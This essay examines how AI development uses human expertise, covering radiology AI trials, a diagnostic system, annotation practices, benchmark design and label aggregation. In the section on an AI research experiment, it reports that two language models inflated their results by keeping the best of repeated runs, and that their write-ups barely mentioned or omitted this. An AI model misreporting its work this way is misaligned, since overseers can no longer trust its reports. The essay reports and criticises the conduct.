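Machine learning seemed to remove the need for experts to state their rules, since a network could find the pattern in enough pairs of images and diagnoses. In their hospital study, Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish know-what, which people can record, from know-how, the practical skill of reaching an answer. Diagnoses on file and labels are both know-what, so training on them leaves out the know-how.

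The five tools got their labels in quite different ways, and the hospital then made new labels for its own trials.

| Tool | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial | What the hospital did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | One of four experts drew each outline, and a certified neuroradiologist revised it | One senior neuroradiologist | Continued |
| Estimates bone age | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Continued |
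| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Continued |
| Finds cancer on mammograms | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist | Left undecided |
| Classifies lesions on breast ultrasound | Biopsies, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Biopsies or a three-month follow-up for some, one radiologist's opinion for most | Left undecided |

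The developers reported impressive scores. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989, and the mammogram tool had an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. For the brain tool, managers used the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a tool and a radiologist each mark 100 pixels and 80 of them overlap, the score is 2 × 80 / 200 = 0.8. The tool's reported scores for three tumour regions were 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84.

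In the hospital's trial, the brain tool marked half the scalp as tumour and missed important parts of the actual tumour. It had been trained on pristine research images, and the hospital's images were messier. This is an ordinary failure on unfamiliar data, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of tacit knowledge.

Other problems had more to do with know-how. In the mammogram study, radiologists looked only at the current image, to make the comparison with the tool fair. In practice, radiologists also look at the patient's earlier images, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The ultrasound tool based its answer on two cropped images and did not use the clinical information that the hospital's radiologists considered very important. The bone-age tool may have learned a different standard from the one those radiologists used.

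The managers then examined their own labels and found that they disagreed about those too. Several accepted ways to outline a brain tumour gave different outlines. One manager said that a label met the department's protocol but that the protocol might not be any good.

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the disappointing results mainly to the limits of using experts' opinions as labels. This explanation fits the breast tools less well, because their developers had relied largely on biopsies and follow-up for labels. The hospital then judged these tools mostly against one radiologist, so where the two disagreed, the tool may well have been right. A manager said that the mammogram model had often been wrong and so had the radiologist.

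Oddly, the two tools with the strongest labels were the ones that stalled. Managers went ahead with the bone-age and brain tools because they had little confidence in the existing methods. One called the current way of measuring tumours "horrible", so almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool only ranked X-rays by urgency, and a radiologist would still read every one. The decision depended less on a tool's accuracy than on what it would replace and who would check it.

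### A system that decides what to ask

The five tools could not request an earlier image or order another test, but by 2026 some systems could do something similar. In October Microsoft presented one, called MAI-DxO, in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first selects questions about the patient's history and identifies relevant findings in the physical examination. It then orders tests, and more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes. A component called an orchestrator organises this by simulating a panel of clinicians working on the case together.

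EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes Microsoft's tests of its AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. On the difficult cases, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who could not. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

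Microsoft reported an earlier version of this comparison in 2025, in which the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had been denied the textbooks, colleagues and other resources that doctors normally rely on. In the new comparison, references helped, but physicians who had them were still right less than half as often as the system. This answers only part of the objection, because the physicians still worked alone. They were also generalists, while specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard.

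Most of the system's ability comes from the language model inside it. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt, and the orchestrator added about four points. It raised a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to almost 69%, and the newer GPT-5.5 from 72% to nearly 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the orchestrator.

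The orchestrator resembles the old expert systems in that its designers specified how a panel should work through a case, which evidently still helps when the case is hard. But the model learned its medical knowledge during training, without a knowledge engineer writing it down. That knowledge included a good deal about which question to ask next, a skill that had looked like a clear example of know-how.

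The test leaves out part of a doctor's skill, because in a simulated case somebody has already examined the patient, noticed the rash and found the right words for it. The scores also don't measure whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will consult the system alongside their normal care.

### Inventing a training method

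Unlike a diagnostic test, where somebody already knows the answer, research requires people to produce new knowledge, which is closer to what Collins and Evans mean by contributory expertise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested whether language models could do original AI research.

Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised processors and no internet access. It asked them to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

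On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after accounting for the extra time. Sol also seemed to have copied methods it already knew. Fable's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than this because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This makes even a useless method look good. If its score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models recognised in their working notes that keeping the best scores would inflate their results, but Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

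Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human technique, but they still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The laser builders who had only the written instructions had much the same difficulty carrying out what they had read.

This was one task, and it does not show a permanent limit. Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

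### Can a language model talk like a specialist?

The write-ups in Epoch's experiment described their methods fluently and in detail, but the methods had little effect. This suggests interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field with its practitioners, without much ability to do the work.

In 2006 Collins tested his own interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, a field he had studied as a sociologist for decades. He and a physicist answered the same questions, and nine specialists compared the anonymous answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist. A leading language model would probably do well on a written test of this kind in many fields. Microsoft's results are indirect evidence for this, since a system would almost certainly need a good command of medical language to reach a rare diagnosis by asking questions.

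Collins has reasons to resist this conclusion. He and Evans rank someone who has only read a field's papers below someone who has spent time talking to its specialists. The physicist Joseph Weber kept publishing claims to have detected gravitational waves long after his colleagues had stopped taking them seriously. An outsider who found one of his late papers in a library would see a physicist writing in a physics journal, and could not know that nobody in the field was reading him.

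The objection is strong against a person reading in a library but weaker against a language model, which has usually learned from reviews, interviews and online arguments as well as papers. Books about Weber, including Collins's own, have also been published. A model still misses what specialists say only to one another and what they have said since its training ended. In a 2024 article, Collins argued that learning from the internet is still not the same as growing up in a society, and that this is why language models can present invented claims as fluently as facts. He allowed that future models might acquire some equivalent of an upbringing.

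If interactional expertise is the ability to hold a conversation with specialists, language models now seem to have it in fields whose specialists write a great deal. How they acquired it matters to their users mainly because it suggests where they will go wrong. A radiologist could reasonably discuss a difficult case with one, though she should be careful about anything her colleagues know but don't publish.

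### Which claims have failed?

The knowledge engineers were wrong to think that expertise consists of rules they could collect by interviewing experts. MYCIN shows that a rule-based program could match specialists in a narrow subject, but in broader subjects such programs kept failing abruptly when a problem went beyond their rules, a limit known as the knowledge cliff.

Many critics were also wrong to conclude that a machine cannot learn what experts cannot say. Roy thought that any system based on extracting and encoding knowledge was doomed, and that a true automated expert would most likely need life experience as well as expert training. MAI-DxO has no life or clinical experience of its own, though in a sense it still depends on life experience, because its models learned from the writing of people who had plenty.

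Collins's claim about collective tacit knowledge looks weaker than it did in 2010, since language was his main example of what machines could not acquire. A narrower version may still hold, because language models learn their conventions from people who follow them. When those people change a convention, the models need new data or someone to describe the change.

Forsythe's point about omissions still holds. A network can learn a pattern that nobody has noticed, but only if the relevant facts are in its data. The ultrasound tool could not learn from clinical information that its developers had left out. Her complaint about relying on a single expert also still applies. When the hospital tested its brain tool in 2019, it treated one senior neuroradiologist's outlines as correct.

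Machine learning also can't supply a standard that experts lack, such as a way to tell which atlas of children's hands is right.

### Who answers for the result?

A colleague who repeated an experiment until she got the result she wanted by chance, and then hid the earlier attempts, would have done something worse than make a mistake. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen's argument in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) centres on whether the same is true of a language model.

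Scientists constantly depend on work that they cannot check. Many philosophers, following John Hardwig, conclude that science is impossible without trust, by which they mean more than reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by the fact that only trust can be betrayed. If a shelf collapses, its owner is disappointed, but if the carpenter knew it would collapse, he has betrayed her. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense.

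Scientific instruments used to fit this picture well enough. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can take responsibility for it. Many AI systems are different because nobody fully understands them, including their developers. Koskinen borrows a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process "essentially" opaque to people if their nature prevents them from knowing everything relevant about it. For example, researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the image. They are still not entirely sure why it works. Koskinen argues that scientists who use such systems depend on something they cannot trust and for which nobody could take full responsibility.

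The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if tests, past successes and expert knowledge show that its results are consistently reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but replies that it justifies only reliance.

Responsibility may not require full understanding, however. Doctors prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to work, even though no one knows exactly how, and they still answer for the prescription. Koskinen also grants that researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, yet nobody concludes that researchers can't be responsible. A person could likewise take responsibility for having tested an AI system properly, for saying where it fails and for deciding to use it.

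The argument is more convincing about choices that involve values. When the hospital tried out its chest tool, managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" so that fewer cases would go to the front of the queue. The managers could explain this decision about which patients could wait, and a patient could object to it. If a network had learned the same priority from its data, nobody would have chosen it or perhaps even noticed it.

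Scientists trust one another largely so that they don't have to check all of each other's work carefully. Because the models in Epoch's experiment oversold their work, Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of an AI system's research this way, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

One proposed solution is to treat a scientist and her AI system as a single agent, for which the scientist takes responsibility. Some philosophers who accept such combined agents require the human to be able to monitor the instrument, which an opaque system prevents. Andy Clark drops this requirement, but Koskinen argues that his view then no longer fits the kind of trust that science needs.

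Whether expertise includes accountability depends on the definition. Grundmann's leaves it out, while Uygun Tunç's comes closer to including it by requiring honesty. It seems best to treat competence and accountability separately, because a machine may be competent without being the kind of thing that can be trusted.

People who consult an expert usually want both. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists sued over a missed diagnosis defend themselves by showing that they followed their profession's accepted practices, even though the answer was wrong. A diagnostic system cannot defend itself in court, so a doctor, a hospital or a company has to do it instead. In Microsoft's planned study, human doctors will still treat the patients and be responsible for their treatment.

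## Whom do machine-learning developers treat as experts?

The hospital that tested five AI tools in 2019 compared them with its own senior radiologists, who are experts by almost any definition. Other teams have used the word more loosely. In 2003, one team tested its software on three graduate students and an undergraduate, whom it called "experts in biology". The undergraduate presumably met about the weakest standard of expertise anyone has proposed, which is knowing more about the subject than most people do.

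Díaz and Smith (2024) mention this example in *What Makes An Expert?*, a review of 112 papers about building machine-learning systems. They searched dblp, a bibliography of more than six million computer science publications, for titles containing "domain expert", "expert knowledge", "human expert" or "non expert". They also tried "expert system" but dropped it because the papers it found rarely discussed a human expert. They divided the papers between them, except for a tenth that both read, and recorded how each paper defined an expert, when experts took part and what they did.

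They found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert in 51 papers, nearly half of the total. They tried to infer the criteria from other details, as with the biology students, but 29 papers gave too little information. The most common bases for calling someone an expert were profession (31 times) and education or certification (30), followed by work experience (20). Some teams used strict criteria. One used board-certified dermatologists, and another used engineers who had maintained machines for more than ten years.

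Most of these figures count codes, the tags that Díaz and Smith attached to papers, and one paper can have several. A dermatologist has both a profession and a certificate, so a paper about dermatologists can count twice. The 31 and the 30 therefore don't add up to 61 papers. Díaz and Smith counted 42 papers that explicitly relied on education or professional standing.

The next table also counts codes. It shows how often experts took part at each stage.

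| Stage | Times experts took part |
|---|---|
| Collecting or labelling data | 44 |
| Evaluation, such as trials with users | 26 |
| Building a representation of knowledge, such as a map of causes | 20 |
| Other algorithm design | 15 |
| Testing accuracy | 15 |
| Choosing variables | 4 |
| Problem formulation | 4 |
| No direct part in development | 17 |

Experts helped decide what a system should predict, and how people should use it, only four times. Counted by role, they supplied data or facts 84 times and advised on a system or helped design it 22 times. In seven of the 84 cases, the team copied material from an official source, such as a website, without consulting anyone. Only 18 papers involved experts at more than one stage.

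Four is probably too low, because a paper may leave out some of what happened. A doctor might have suggested the whole project, for example, without the paper mentioning it. But the true number would have to be much higher for problem formulation to look like a normal part of an expert's role.

A bigger problem is that dblp searches only titles. A paper called "Finding breast cancer on mammograms" would not appear, even if twenty radiologists had labelled its images. The missing papers might define their experts less carefully, since authors who put "expert" in the title may take unusual care to define it. But authors who write "radiologists" instead may well be more specific, like the developers of the hospital's chest X-ray tool, who gave their radiologists' years of experience. We therefore can't tell from the review what share of all machine-learning papers leave their experts undefined.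 Its examples also run from 1997 to 2021, before most work on today's language models.

### Farmers as data collectors

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources, where specialists such as farmers and radiologists are crucial to collecting data. The developers treated these specialists as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. They blamed the specialists for poor data and saw them as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, or even as datasets themselves.

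They then tried to improve the data by disciplining the people who gathered it. According to a passage quoted in the essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, their methods included surveillance and "gamification", which means rewarding work with game-like incentives such as points.

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, which here means using experts in ways that ignore or devalue most of what they know. The word usually means that workers lose a skill because a machine or a simpler procedure has made it unnecessary. Suppose a developer asks a farmer to photograph fifty leaves a day against a white card. The farmer may know that the leaves are yellow because the rains came late, not because of the disease the developer is looking for, but the app accepts only photographs. The farmer still knows how to farm, but to the developer the photographs look like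 something anyone with a phone could take.

The interviews are good evidence of what developers thought, but weak evidence of why the data were poor. A farmer who skipped a field may have been careless with a dull, repetitive task, or may have known that the field was under water. A developer looking at the gap in a spreadsheet can't tell which. Thakkar, Ismail and colleagues, including Sambasivan, used a better design for such questions in a study of public health data in India. They interviewed frontline health workers and the people who manage the data, as well as the developers.

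Developers ask experts only for data because this has often worked. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes a belief common in the field, that a new problem needs only a new set of examples. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has gone further, arguing that building specialists' knowledge into AI systems holds back progress. According to the essay, though, Sutton's cases, such as chess and Go, have clear right answers. By contrast, a team working on car finance struggled even to define what its model should predict.

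The essay predates today's language models, which have made Sutton's view look stronger. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, got most of its ability from a general model, and its designers added only a procedure for using it. But the car finance example still holds, because it is about choosing what to predict, not how well a model predicts it. Even if developers are right that more data will beat hand-written rules, they may collect data for the wrong question.

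Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to treat local specialists as full technical experts who help create both datasets and models. Their interviews can't show whether this would improve the models.

Some projects already define expertise by what people do. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) reports interviews with ten developers and seven domain experts. It defines domain experts as practitioners who worked closely with field staff, users and developers, passed on what users needed, and watched how the system affected local work. This definition doesn't require a degree, but it describes someone very like the go-between whom Collins and Evans recommended for the Cumbrian sheep farmers. The field staff, who may know most about the work, become people the expert consults. Díaz and Smith similarly worry that when specialists in human-computer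 interaction speak for the people a system will affect, their formal expertise may shut those people out.

### Colleagues who can say no

A developer may be able to discipline a farmer who collects data for the project, but not a colleague in another department. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, draws on four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company given the pseudonym Weave. Its developers needed help from store managers, finance managers and the people who allocate stock, none of whom worked for them. Such colleagues may not have time to help, be unable to put what they know into words, or fear that the finished tool will replace them. Complaining to their bosses doesn't work well, because it looks like informing on them.

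The study compares two projects by the same developers, who obtained the expertise they needed in one but not the other. They did better when it was clear whose job a task was, when the task was central to that job, and when everyone did it in much the same way.

To see why this might matter, suppose one office in a company decides how many coats to send to each shop. Its staff spend most of the day on this and use roughly the same method. A developer knows which office to visit, the staff have a reason to care about the tool, and two or three of them can describe the work for everyone. If each shop manager instead adjusts the numbers occasionally, in her own way, the developer has to find out who does what and then question many people about something they hardly think of as their job.

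Two projects can't show which of the three conditions mattered most. The explanation still improves on one that Narayanan and colleagues criticise in earlier research, which tended to blame failures on developers' poor choice or use of interviewing techniques. It also suggests a bias in whose knowledge gets into a system. A developer with a deadline will probably learn from the office that handles coats and leave out what the shop managers know, even if the managers are right about their own customers.

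Willing experts may still not understand what developers want from them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes domain experts who were helping to write the criteria for an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. They began to fully understand the judge's role only when the developers showed them sample scores with the judge's explanations. The study recommends training and a clear statement of each expert's role. In Collins and Evans's terms, these experts needed some interactional expertise in machine learning before they could contribute their own expertise.

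### Who labels language data?

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger review of practice in natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language. It covers 1,603 papers from the field's main conferences and one journal between 2018 and 2025. Because one paper may use different annotators for different tasks, they counted tasks and found 2,667.

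A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did most of the reading. Twelve academics first coded 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two academics working separately had agreed with each other (79.2%). The human work cost about €6,300, or €88 a task, though this included double-checking and discussion. Running the model over the full collection cost €8,300, or about €3 a task. Such prices tempt developers to use fewer experts, or to replace them with a model once it agrees with them well enough.

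The papers described annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks. The two reviews used different standards, so this figure can't be compared directly with Díaz and Smith's result, which looks far worse. The newer review counts "students in a related field" as a description of expertise. Its coding scheme also separates tasks that need no specialist knowledge from tasks where the paper doesn't report annotators' expertise, so the 86.5% may include tasks that required no expertise. The human coders also agreed less often on expertise than on some other categories.

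Readers learn much less about how the annotators prepared. The papers reported training for only 18.7% of tasks and language proficiency for 24%, and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. Without the guidelines, readers can't tell whether experts who agreed had reached the same judgement or followed the same instruction.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "manual annotation", so these rates may be higher than in the field as a whole. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the field introduced a checklist for authors that covers such details, but reporting did not jump sharply and improved more slowly afterwards. Authors also say less about annotators who judge a model's output than about those who create a dataset, even though a paper's main claim often depends on those judgements.

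### Specialists for hire

Companies now recruit professionals to train and test language models. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes these professionals from the microworkers around the world who label large amounts of general material. Doctors label medical data and lawyers label legal answers, which is technically the same type of work but requires knowledge that most microworkers don't have.

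An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center analysed thousands of job advertisements from one such company, Mindrift, a subsidiary of the data firm Toloka. The advertisements offered work to highly skilled "AI tutors" and trainers but did not guarantee any. The investigation concludes that companies like this use the people who sign up as collateral to win contracts from large technology firms. Advertisements are better evidence of what a company offers than of its motives. But if the conclusion is right, a company benefits from having a thousand doctors on its books even if most of them never label anything, because the list of their credentials impresses clients.

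Ordinary annotators may have their own expertise. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, studied how 52 clients on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk hire and deal with data workers. They argue that these workers are domain experts because nobody knows a dataset more intimately than the people who collected and labelled it, yet important discussions often exclude them. The argument is convincing when the domain is the dataset itself. Someone who has labelled 5,000 chest X-rays by following a guideline probably knows which instruction makes no sense and which images fit no category, but she still doesn't know whether a particular shadow is a tumour.

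### Who writes the tests?

Developers also need experts to write the benchmarks on which they compare models. The organisers of four recent ones made quite different demands.

HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations about health, relies mainly on physicians as experts. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics, or lists of criteria, for scoring a model's answers. Recruiting physicians from so many countries should bring in different kinds of medical practice, but not the views of nurses, pharmacists or patients, who might notice other faults in an answer.

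OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) defines experts by their career success. Contributors needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They based 1,320 tasks on their own work, and other specialists reviewed each task at least three times. This is far more checking than most of the papers Díaz and Smith reviewed describe. But requiring promotion and management responsibility would exclude an excellent bookkeeper who chose not to become a manager.

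The choice of occupations excludes many more people. The team took the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and selected from each up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, for 44 in all. It left out manual work, tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge and tasks that involve talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and hope to widen later versions. For now, a high score on GDPval shows that a model can produce documents that professionals like, which is only part of their expertise.

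The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* selected questions as well as people (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Academics and other specialists wrote its 2,500 questions. Each question first went to leading language models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. Several reviewers with graduate-level knowledge then commented on the remaining questions, and organisers and expert reviewers decided which to accept. In principle, this process could suit an unknown talent like the young Ramanujan, since a question's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. It is less suited to a hill farmer's knowledge of when to sell lambs, because each question must have a short answer that is easy to verify. A question with a wrong answer can also be accepted if the reviewers miss the mistake.

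The weakest check on expertise is in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which tests how AI affects people's wellbeing. Outside reviewers assessed whether its example conversations properly tested what they were supposed to test. The reviewers had backgrounds in fields such as psychology and communication, but their expertise in more specific subjects, including autonomy and creativity, was self-reported. They judged the examples adequate in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and found them inadequate in three. Their willingness to criticise is encouraging. But no institution certifies experts on how chatbots affect autonomy, and without a credential or a test of skill, readers have little evidence of the reviewers' expertise beyond their own descriptions.

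### Selecting for judgement

The company Forum AI tries to test how candidate experts think. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe its method for building automated judges of AI answers on subjects such as health, finance and politics. They consider knowledge of the field necessary but not sufficient, so they also look for "evaluative judgment", the ability to assess reasoning under uncertainty, separate evidence from interpretation and notice when an answer that sounds adequate rests on an unstated assumption.

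They favour people whose jobs expose their conclusions to challenge, such as analysts, investigators and scholars. Before joining a panel, every candidate works through practice cases, some already scored and some ambiguous. The company says it checks how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is, not whether the answers match its own. It also chooses panellists from a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds, so that no one faction sets the standard.

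Senior experts then explain how they judge particular AI answers, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. A second group of experts uses these standards to label more answers, and engineers adjust the automated judge to match those labels as closely as possible. If experts still disagree for good reasons after a larger group has discussed a case, the company decides it by majority vote.

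The first application was to news. Forum AI measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. When two experts applied the standards to new cases, their alpha was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the quality of sources and 0.72 on neutrality. The automated judge matched the experts on sources much better than an ordinary language model did.

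These results show that experts can apply the standards fairly consistently, but not that the standards are right or that the experts' evaluative judgement explains the consistency. Testing the latter would require comparing this panel with one chosen by credentials alone. That comparison would be worthwhile because many of these experts, including former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and tenured scholars, also have impressive credentials.

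Goldfarb and colleagues base their method partly on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and gives its practitioners plenty of feedback. A radiologist may later learn from a biopsy that she was wrong, but it is hard to think of similar feedback for a journalist judging neutrality. Forum AI has therefore started with one of the subjects where its own theory gives the least support for trusting experts. Its warning that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework" is sound, but here Forum AI is also describing and testing its own method.

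### The case for credentials

Developers who rely on credentials have good reasons, the first of which is cost. A company can check a medical licence in minutes, while testing a doctor's skill requires cases with known answers and someone to mark them. Experts' time is already expensive. To score one model, GDPval's expert graders made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour. The total was about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, not including any time spent testing the graders.

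Credentials are also easy to audit. If a paper says that board-certified dermatologists labelled its images, a reader knows what the labellers had to do to qualify, and an auditor with their names can look them up. If it says only "experts", as many papers in Díaz and Smith's review more or less did, nobody outside the team can judge whether to trust the labels. Outsiders also struggle to check a private assessment of someone's judgement unless the assessor publishes the cases and the scoring.

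The third reason, liability, is weaker than it looks. A professional body can discipline a licensed doctor, and a hospital that buys a tool may want to know that licensed doctors approved its labels. But while a doctor who misreads a scan is accountable to the patient, it is much less clear to whom she is accountable if she mislabels a training image, particularly when the developer combines her label with nine others. A credential makes it easier to find out who supplied the labels, but it doesn't make that person responsible for what the system does.

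The main objection is that a developer may choose a readily available credential even when it certifies something other than the knowledge needed. Díaz and Smith describe a study by Desmond Patton and colleagues in which graduate students in social work and members of the community concerned annotated Twitter posts, looking for ones that might predict violence offline. The community members recognised details about gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had helped to train the students. Nobody knows whether the community members' labels would have produced a better model. But the task required knowing what particular young people meant by particular words, which a social work degree does not certify.

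Developers could easily test that knowledge with, say, twenty old posts that each have two plausible meanings. They would first need someone they trust to explain what the writers meant, but only once, and could then test anyone, with or without a degree. Someone who guesses has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so a candidate who manages it almost certainly knows something.

For choosing mammogram annotators, a licence plus a short test on old cases with known outcomes is hard to improve on. For annotating teenagers' posts to predict violence, requiring a degree would exclude some of the best annotators, and a test is mostly sufficient on its own. Neither credentials nor tests show whom developers should ask about what the system should predict. A radiologist can say which findings would change a patient's treatment, but no profession licenses people to decide whether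 software should predict violence from teenagers' posts.

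## When judgements differ, whose answer becomes the correct label?

Annotators disagree even when a team has chosen them well. Suppose five people read a teenager's post, and three label it "harmless" while two label it "threat". Most training methods need one label for each post, so the team needs a rule for combining the five answers into one, a step developers call aggregation. The rule determines whose judgement the model learns to copy. It usually also determines which answers count as correct when developers test the model, because the test labels tend to come from the same annotators.

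### Counting votes and weighing them

The simplest rule is majority voting, which labels this post "harmless". A majority can be more accurate than a single annotator. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896) and a majority of five about 94%. But every vote counts equally, so three people clicking at random can outvote two who read the post carefully.

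In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weighs votes by the reliability of the people who cast them. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had judged patients' fitness for surgery, with no record of the right answers. Anyone who knew the answers could have scored the anaesthetists, and anyone who knew the scores could have worked out the likeliest answers. Dawid and Skene estimated both together. Applied to the posts, a common version of the procedure is:

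1. Give every post its majority label for now.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these labels, and estimate how often that annotator says "threat" when the post is a threat and when it is harmless.
3. Use these rates to calculate how probable each label is for every post.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the procedure ends by rating the three who said "harmless" as 90% reliable and the two who said "threat" as 60% reliable, and that both labels were equally likely beforehand. If the post is harmless, the three are right and the two are wrong, which has a probability of:

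0.9³ × 0.4² = 0.11664

If it is a threat, the three are wrong and the two are right:

0.1³ × 0.6² = 0.00036

The first number is 324 times the second, so the model favours "harmless" by 324 to 1.

Here the model's answer matches the majority's. If the ratings were swapped, so that the two who said "threat" were 90% reliable and the three who said "harmless" were 60% reliable, the model would give odds of 24 to 1 for "threat", against the majority. The method is good for cases like this, where three careless people would otherwise outvote two careful ones.

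### When the majority is wrong

The ratings of 90% and 60% measure how well each annotator agrees with labels that the annotators produced, not with an answer key. This is a problem if most of them lack the same piece of knowledge.

Suppose the same five annotators label 100 posts. All five correctly label the 60 whose meaning is plain. The other 40 contain threats in local slang that only two annotators understand. The other three read them as harmless, so majority voting labels all 40 incorrectly. Measured against the majority labels, those three appear 100% reliable and the two who understood the slang appear 60% reliable, although the two were right about all 100 posts and the three about only 60.

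The Dawid-Skene procedure starts from these labels, gives more weight to the three annotators in the next round, and never corrects the error. It estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it would record the other two annotators' knowledge of the slang as a bias toward seeing threats where there are none.

More posts of the same kind would not help, because the wrong explanation fits the votes better than the right one. It requires only two annotators to be unreliable, while the right one requires three. The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but these three make the same mistake for the same reason. Information from outside the votes would help, such as a few slang posts whose meaning the team had already confirmed.

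A newer method replaces the record of mistakes with a single number. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each annotator one expertise score, β, between 0 and 1, and learn the scores while they train the language model. If there are K possible labels, the method assumes that:

P(annotator gives label y) = β × P(model gives label y) + (1 − β) / K

An annotator with a score of 0 is guessing, and one with a score of 1 answers as the model does. If there are two labels and the model gives a post an 80% probability of being harmless, the predicted chance that an annotator will say "harmless" is 77% for a score of 0.9 and 53% for a score of 0.1. Training adjusts the model and the scores together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Annotators whose labels fit no pattern the model can learn end up with low scores, so their labels have little influence. Unlike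 majority voting and Dawid-Skene, the method works even if each post has only one label.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on four sets of text labelled by real annotators. They used only the best and worst annotators in each set, so quality varied more than usual. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the smaller of the two models they trained.

| What annotators judged | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM | Trained on the correct labels |
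|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Opinions in film reviews | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

Weighting the annotators helped in the first three sets. The Reddit annotators were all trained and about equally good, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently.

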